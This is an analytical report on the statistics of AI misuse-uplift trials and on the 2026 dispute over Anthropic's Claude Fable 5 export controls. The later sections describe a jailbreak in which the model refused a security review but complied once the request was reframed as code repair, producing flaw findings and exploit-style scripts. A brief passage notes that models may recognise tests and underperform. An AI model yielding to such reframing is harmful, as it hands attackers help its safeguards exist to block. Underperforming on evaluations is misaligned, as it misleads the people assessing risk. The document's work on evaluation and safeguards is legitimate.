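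Because the trial's confidence interval includes both 1 (no difference) and 2 (a doubling), a developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift" while an agency reports, also truthfully, that the trial has not ruled out a doubling. These reports are compatible because a significance test only checks whether the data would be hard to explain if the model made no difference. Almost any result from a small trial could be explained that way.

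When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An equivalence test would distinguish "no uplift found" from "uplift ruled out". Unlike the usual test, it starts from the assumption that the model adds a worrying amount, and rejects this only if the data make it implausible. Before the trial, the parties agree on a margin, the largest ratio they would still regard as unimportant. Afterwards they check whether the top of the interval lies below that margin. (A full equivalence test also sets a lower margin, but only the upper one matters for a safety decision.) With the customary 5% risk of a wrong all-clear,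 the top of the interval for the novices' trial is about 2.3. The table shows the verdict for three possible margins, and the trial size that would give an 80% chance of ruling out each one if 6.6% of people succeeded with or without AI.

| Margin agreed in advance | Verdict on the 2025 trial | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Not ruled out | About 1,070 |
| 2 times | Not ruled out | About 370 |
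| 3 times | Ruled out | About 150 |

The same nine successes clear the models at a margin of 3 but not at a margin of 2, so anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the data can choose the verdict. Statistics alone can't determine the right margin, because it depends on how much added risk people will accept. Hong and colleagues describe the average benefit as modest, partly because their combined analysis makes an effect above 2.6 times unlikely. Whether a benefit just below 2.6 times would be modest depends on what the extra people who succeed could then do.

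### Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic attached numerical limits to a trial it ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans. Anthropic's system card, its published report on tests of the model, gives an average mark of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for people who had Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70 times.

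Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the relevant capability threshold, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

The arithmetic supports that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe how much individual marks varied, the interval around 2.53 runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 with nine people in each group. If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average, it runs from about 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include values above 2.8, so a result of 2.53 can't show that the true uplift is acceptable.

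The trial could not have reached the upper limit. The control group averaged 25%, so even an average of 100% in the other group would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw gain of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. A multiplier depends heavily on how well the control group does, so anyone who states a limit as a multiplier needs to check that the trial could reach it.

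Anthropic's 2.53 does not contradict the 0.79 from the laboratory trial, because Anthropic compared average marks for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared the shares of people who finished physical work. Every plan in Anthropic's trial contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic calls written exercises "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

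### The argument over GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) set off an early public dispute over the statistics of uplift. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 and internet access and the other half internet access only. All participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the differences were not statistically significant.

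That last finding depended on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Without it, somebody who makes 50 comparisons should expect two or three false alarms by chance. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, and if it counted all 50 combinations, each difference had to meet a threshold of 0.1%. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

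Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction inappropriate. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether people were more accurate with the model, and so needed only one test. He added that groups of 25 were very small, and that failing to find an effect can't prove there is none.

Marcus had a good case on the main test, but the small groups weaken his own figures too. He pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. The interval around that fourfold ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so their results are weaker evidence than five independent coin flips,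 because a slightly abler group could have come out ahead on every task.

OpenAI had conceded part of the point in its original report, writing that ordinary methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a danger may be far worse when the purpose is early warning. The 2025 laboratory trial avoided the dispute over corrections because its researchers had registered a single main outcome beforehand, but it still had too few successes.

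RAND, a US research organisation, published a similar exercise in the same month as OpenAI, comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND then announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results, because the exercise covered only planning. He made the same criticism of OpenAI's conclusion.

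### One rule for four kinds of weapon

Researchers at Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, have since tried to settle the rules before collecting the data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) sets out who may take part, what an attack plan has to cover and how large a gain counts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants needed at least one college course in the relevant science but could not have finished a degree in it, except in the nuclear part of the study, where no minimum applied.

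The researchers applied the criteria to an unreleased model in a study with 527 participants, who wrote plans that nobody carried out. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model's help on the second. A second group planned only without the model, and a third only with it. Comparing the groups let the researchers separate the model's help with writing a plan from scratch from its help with improving an existing one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

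The framework counts a gain as "material" if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale, for example ten points out of 100. The gain has to meet both criteria for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The model helped least with biological weapons, the subject of most earlier trials. For chemical weapons it gave no scientific uplift, though its help with the operational side of existing plans came near the threshold. A developer that has shown little uplift for biological weapons therefore can't assume the same for other weapons. Amazon then trained the model further to address the radiological problem, updated its filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

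The experts also judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. But only the radiological plans were materially better than what people achieved with the internet. Without a control group, an official who saw only the model's answers would have rated the two dangers about equally.

The framework is limited as evidence of safety because it places every result that doesn't show uplift below the threshold, including unclear ones. The strict correction and the double requirement make false alarms rare but missed effects more likely. "No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the study did not demonstrate a material gain. To rule one out, the researchers would have had to show that the top of the interval was below 10% of the scale.

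Another criterion compares the experts' estimates of success with the historical record, which makes some domains look worse than others for reasons unrelated to the model. In one database, attackers used a weapon in 3 of 42 radiological plots and 23 of 89 biological plots, so the thresholds were 7% and 26%. The experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering a weapon, which is well above the radiological threshold but below the biological one. The criterion also uses only plans made with the model's help, so it measures how likely those plans are to succeed rather than how much the model added.

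### Giving rival models the same task

A replication test starts from something that the disputed model has already done, such as finding a flaw in a program, and checks whether other models can do it too. It needs no human participants, so a company can run one quickly. It also compares the model directly with its rivals, which a trial with an internet-only control group does not. Anthropic relied on replication in its dispute over Claude Fable 5. A careful test would involve these steps:

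1. Record exactly what the original model received, including the prompts, files and tools, and how many attempts it needed.
2. Choose rival models that were available on the date in question.
3. Give them the same material without hints drawn from the answer, which the testers now know.
4. Run every model many times, including the original, and count the successes.
5. Repeat the exercise on a random sample of the original model's other successes.

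If a rival model reproduces a result, withdrawing the original model would not have kept that result from a determined user. But one success is very little evidence that the original model adds nothing on other tasks. If a rival reproduces all of five findings picked at random, then at the usual 95% confidence level it might still be unable to reproduce as many as 45% of the rest. After 20 successes out of 20, the figure is still about 14%. These limits don't apply if the developer picked the findings because they looked easy.

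Repetition can also hide a difference in reliability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a test that stops at the first success would give it the same result as a model that succeeds nearly every time. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise the right answer. Someone looking for a software flaw can often try each suggestion and discard the failures. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on Anthropic's questions about unusual biology, but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker would not know which answers were correct.

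A failure to replicate a result with a rival model is also ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the testers may not know how to get the best performance from a competitor's product. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, which a jailbreak might remove.

Small differences in trial conditions can outweigh the differences between models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned the laboratory recovery of a virus, each group with a different Claude model. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be the least useful of the three. All participants had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the others over three, which could explain some of the gap between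 the two Opus models. Chance could also account for much of it, because each group had only 10 to 12 members.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but a score of 60% doesn't measure risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to estimate risk from such a score. Analysts first estimate the risk without AI as the product of four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They then choose a benchmark relevant to one or more of these factors. Experts estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score, and state a most likely value and a range. Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and recalculates the total to produce a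 spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to break into companies. An attempt has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10% without AI, so 2% of attempts succeed. That makes 20 successes a year, and at $1 million each the yearly loss is $20 million. A new model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark. Experts think a model with this score would most likely raise the success rate of the hardest stage from 10% to 20%, but that the new rate could be anywhere from 12% to 40%. The most likely added loss is therefore $20 million a year, with a range of $4 million to $60 million that comes entirely from the experts' judgement about that one stage.

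The calculation makes the judgement open to challenge. An agency that disagrees can name the stage it disputes, and both sides can compare the forecast with later events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when recorded losses show no change, which would be a clear reason to review the risk model. The same method can also estimate how much risk one AI model adds beyond another, provided that the benchmark can tell them apart.

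Test scores often can't show how much a model adds. By 2025 Anthropic considered a test of virology knowledge saturated, because even one of its older models had beaten the average expert score of 22.1%. Scores can also change for reasons that don't matter to an attacker. On one virology task, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, and its predecessor Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps the marking scheme rewarded, and did not believe the newer model was less capable.

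The weakest step in the evidence is inferring what a person can do from a model's score. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on biology benchmarks, but hardly any participants finished the core laboratory work. In another 2026 study, however, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both results, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If so, using the same formula to convert scores into uplift would give the wrong answer for at least one of these activities. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) focuses on the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real risk.

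### The people, the model and the effort

The losing side in a dispute can nearly always object that the experimenters tested the wrong people. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts because experts could already plan an attack, whereas most safety frameworks are concerned with people who could not do so before. But several results suggest that models give more help to people who know more. OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons, but was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that the test results did not clearly establish the claim about novices. In its chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was more useful to people with more expertise, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet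 alone.

Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, by a factor of more than three, but it is impossible to tell from those figures how much of the gap came from expertise, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent part of their time trying to get round its refusals.

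Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included an exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology, in which every team had the model. Two of the three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three teams led by specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. If all six teams were equally good, the generalists would do at least this well by chance one time in five. Because no teams worked without the model, the exercise also could not measure how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

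Developers sometimes cite novices' lack of hands-on skill as a protection in itself. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on it and argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

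Trials also go out of date. The 153 novices finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, by which time newer models were on sale. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In November 2026 researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result. A finding of little uplift therefore becomes less reliable as models improve. Evidence that an older model helped substantially more than the internet alone stays useful for longer, because a more capable successor is unlikely to help less.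 But it won't show how much the successor adds beyond what rival models offer.

A low result may also reflect how people used the model. Drawing out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and some people hardly used the models. Yet those who used them more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed much, though better technique might have. Anthropic expects that better prompts and supporting software could remove some of Mythos 5's faults, such as invented citations. A determined attacker has longer than eight weeks to learn these techniques and can share them.

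Newer models tend to recognise tests, which can distort a comparison in either direction. If the disputed model underperforms because it recognises a test, the testers will underestimate what it adds. If a rival does so in a replication test, it will appear unable to do something that it could do for a real user, and the disputed model will look more exceptional than it is. Standard benchmark questions are probably easier for a model to recognise as a test than weeks of ordinary requests from novices, which is another reason to pay for the slower trials with novices.

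## Why did Anthropic and the US government disagree about Claude Fable 5?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested other models on the same work, found that they could do it too, and argued that the bypass had added no danger. Officials kept the order in place. As Just Security noted, the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so its position is known mostly from what officials told reporters, often anonymously.

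### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that provides the model for defensive security work. Fable 5's protections against hackers include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests and answers that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, the company, the US government, the UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the release, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also warned at the time that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

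Some officials were already uneasy about the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report on an earlier dispute over access to Mythos. According to the report, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

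A week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine new models. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. But according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials accused Anthropic of disregarding the order by releasing the model before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it.

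Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Herrera and Nolan report that its researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

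On Friday, June 12, after a series of tense calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Harvard Law Review describes as a licence requirement under the export rules.

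### What did the government tell Anthropic?

The two sides disagree about how long Anthropic had to act. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and other officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of requests. These accounts are partly compatible. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., and Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours later, so there was time for hours of argument after the deadline. But if serious talks began early on Friday, the 1 p.m. call can't have been the first warning. Reporters have not established when those talks began.

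Anthropic and the government also disagree about what the government asked for. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, published the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says instead that officials demanded the withdrawal of Fable 5 on the first call without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

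Anthropic also said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company did know about Amazon's findings, because Amazon had reported them directly, and it had already sent a research paper on the bypass to an outside expert. But officials had not told Anthropic what danger they saw in those findings or what remedy would satisfy them. Amodei therefore responded to Amazon's report by arguing that the bypass was narrow, while the officials may have had a larger worry.

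*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the bypass. If the suspicion did influence the decision, comparing Fable 5 with other models could not have addressed that concern.

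A week after the order, Trump said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His comments are hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the company had dismissed a warning, unless he was talking only about how it behaved after the letter.

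### Anthropic's replication results

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gave fuller results on June 30, reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried both tasks on other models.

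| Model | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes |

Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. On June 13, someone who wanted this help could still get it from OpenAI, from Anthropic itself or from Moonshot, a Chinese company that an order to Anthropic does not bind. The marginal risk of what the bypass released was therefore close to zero against a post-AI baseline.

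Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how often it succeeded, so the models could differ in reliability in ways the results don't show. Even Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration, so that task was too easy to distinguish the models. The results support the claim that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but they are weak evidence of what a different bypass might give them.

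In the same post, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It said that the safeguards kept Fable 5 from offering any unique offensive abilities. Its case therefore depended not only on the replication results but also on the safeguards continuing to block what only the underlying model could do.

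Some of Anthropic's defenders did make the broader claim. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet models and a Kimi model could review code in a similar way. The signatories were well placed to know what these tools could do in daily work, but most of them had not read the report they were arguing about.

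### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic sent the paper to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

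Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass". People who defend software need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and confirm that the fix works, and she thought no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Administration officials still distrusted her and called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but that label does not address her technical points.

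Part of the disagreement was over what to call the final product. Moussouris described scripts that test a repair. Anthropic described code that demonstrates an exploit, and people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", the usual term for such code. The labels probably refer to much the same thing. Defenders often check that a flaw is gone by trying to exploit it, so the same short program can serve a defender or an attacker. Kahn similarly points out that the model had to find each flaw before it could fix it.

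*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a blog post, objects to Moussouris's reading on the grounds that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse even safe-looking security questions, because most of them are also useful to attackers. That defenders ask such questions every day therefore doesn't show that the safeguard worked. Anthropic's account supports this objection. The company called the request a borderline case, of a kind that its filters deliberately blocked out of caution, and accepted that the technique had got past them. So Anthropic and Moussouris agreed that the output was harmless but disagreed about whether a safeguard had failed.

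Officials described a much more serious failure, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business. If they were right, Anthropic's replication results would be irrelevant, because no smaller model could match those abilities. But neither Moussouris's reading nor Anthropic's account supports their claim. Even the sources who told Axios that the findings threatened national security said that Amazon had reached only "portions" of the model. Officials have published nothing to support their claim, although they may have had unpublished evidence from the other companies.

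### What did officials compare?

An administration official gave Axios the clearest explanation. The official said the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration before release so that the national security agencies could prepare. This claim is about the underlying model's capability, so it doesn't depend on whether Haiku 4.5 can find the flaws in Amazon's code sample.

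The orders also suggest that officials were worried about who could reach the model's full abilities, not only about the fault in Fable 5's filter. Amazon's bypass was a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, yet Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen organisations. Two weeks later, it let Mythos 5 return first, to users on an approved list. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that Bessent had been worried about the model's abilities since April, when he met bank chiefs and the head of the Federal Reserve to discuss Mythos.

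All of this is inference. In the June letter, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why they applied. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such assessments were the job of another part of the department, CAISI. His testimony again suggests that the government judged the model as a whole, but it doesn't reveal what the evaluators compared the model with.

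The premise about capability was well founded, and not only on Anthropic's description. *Behold Mythos!* records that the new model led cybersecurity evaluations at its launch, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises. The signatories of the open letter could reply that rival models also wrote working exploits, but matching a model on common tasks does not mean matching it on the hardest ones.

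The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would let attackers carry out 1,000 more break-ins a year than they could with any other model, and that the chance of such a failure within the year is 2%. The reported bypass adds no break-ins, because other models give the same help, but releasing the model still adds an expected 20 break-ins. Anthropic measured the harm added by the bypass, while officials appear to have been concerned with the expected harm from the release as a whole.

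The officials' comparison is also incomplete. Withdrawing the model took it away from defenders, including Glasswing partners who used it to repair important software, and any break-ins those repairs would have prevented count against the withdrawal. Moussouris also expected the advantage over other models to be brief, with many foreign and open-weight systems matching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. The underlying model was just as capable on release day, June 9, as on June 12, so if capability alone justified the order, officials had the same grounds for it at release. Amazon's report could justify a change of mind only if it made a wider failure look more likely.

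### When does a narrow bypass point to a wider failure?

How much a narrow bypass reveals depends on how often good safeguards have one. In the example above, the chance of a complete failure was 2% before Amazon's report. Assume that safeguards heading for complete failure would show a narrow bypass in their first week 90% of the time. If sound safeguards also show one 60% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the report raises the chance of complete failure only slightly:

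**(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) = 3%**

If sound safeguards show one only 5% of the time, the same formula gives 27%. The expected number of break-ins rises from 20 to 30 in the first case and to about 270 in the second.

The first case is closer to what specialists say about current models. Anthropic held that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrow jailbreaks, and many of the experts Herrera and Nolan describe agreed that all models could be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix existed. On that view, finding a jailbreak within days was unsurprising and should have changed few minds. According to The Decoder, an official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. Every developer knows this about its own models, so if that knowledge were enough to justify withdrawal, it would justify withdrawing every capable model.

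The design of Fable 5's filters made a harmless bypass especially likely. A filter that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some of them, so Anthropic also blocked ambiguous requests and a wide range of probably harmless ones, which it called a safety margin. A user who bypasses the filter may therefore get answers only to requests within this margin. Anthropic called such cases minor jailbreaks, less serious than narrow harmful or universal ones, and put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in this category.

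Without the safety margin, Fable 5 might have repaired the code, and Amazon would have had no bypass to report. The older Claude models that did the same work needed no bypass, according to Anthropic. An authority that counts bypasses without considering what the model produces as a result would therefore penalise the more cautious developer. It would also give developers a reason to narrow their margins so that fewer requests count as forbidden.

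Still, a harmless bypass can be a bad sign if its cause could also affect dangerous requests. Here the filter's response depended on how the researchers presented a request, even though the work involved was much the same. If the filter judged more dangerous requests in the same way, presenting them differently might get them through too. Testers could check this by trying the technique on a random sample of the tasks that the safeguards most need to block, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. If it failed on all 60 tasks in a sample, they could be 95% confident that it worked on fewer than about 5% of such tasks. A few successes would have given officials a much stronger case than Amazon's report did.

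Anthropic stated that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos class of models, but published no figures of this kind. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before release, which is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The same testing had evidently left this bypass open, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

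A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened had Anthropic moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of "dismissing as isolated" what Amazon had found. Anthropic's strategy depended on catching successful attacks and stopping them quickly, which is partly why it kept customers' data for 30 days. If it were slow to take reports seriously, a dangerous bypass would stay open for longer, raising the chance of a wider failure. But Anthropic had sent the report out for expert review, which is some evidence that it took the report seriously, and judging a finding minor is different from ignoring it. The two sides give conflicting accounts of whether Amodei refused to act.

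### How the dispute ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knew how to build. Two days later, Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak was. This demand was more achievable because it allowed for some jailbreaks.

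Commerce partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which Lutnick referred to "significant progress" and found appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods reaching unauthorised recipients. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, which Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted while the Pentagon and the NSA considered it, although other agencies had decided that it could safely return.

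The administration lifted the controls on the evening of June 30, and Fable 5 went back online on July 1. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Access to Mythos 5 beyond an approved set of US organisations was still under discussion.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%.) In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did block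 the technique, but she was right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders.

When the new filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's replication test, so the user may still get the help they asked for. By Anthropic's comparison, the fix removed almost no risk, because other models could already provide that help. The fix makes more sense as a response to the officials' concern, since it closes one route into the more capable model and shows that Anthropic can close such routes quickly.

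CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new filter can't be the whole reason the policy changed, because the government's own testers also considered the old safeguards strong. However, Anthropic had an interest in presenting the tests favourably, and its account includes no scores. CAISI may also have reached this view only after the order, in which case officials may have learned during the talks that the safeguards were better than they had feared.

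Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These commitments mostly concern future models and warnings, which suggests that officials had wanted more notice and a more responsive partner at least as much as a repair to one filter.

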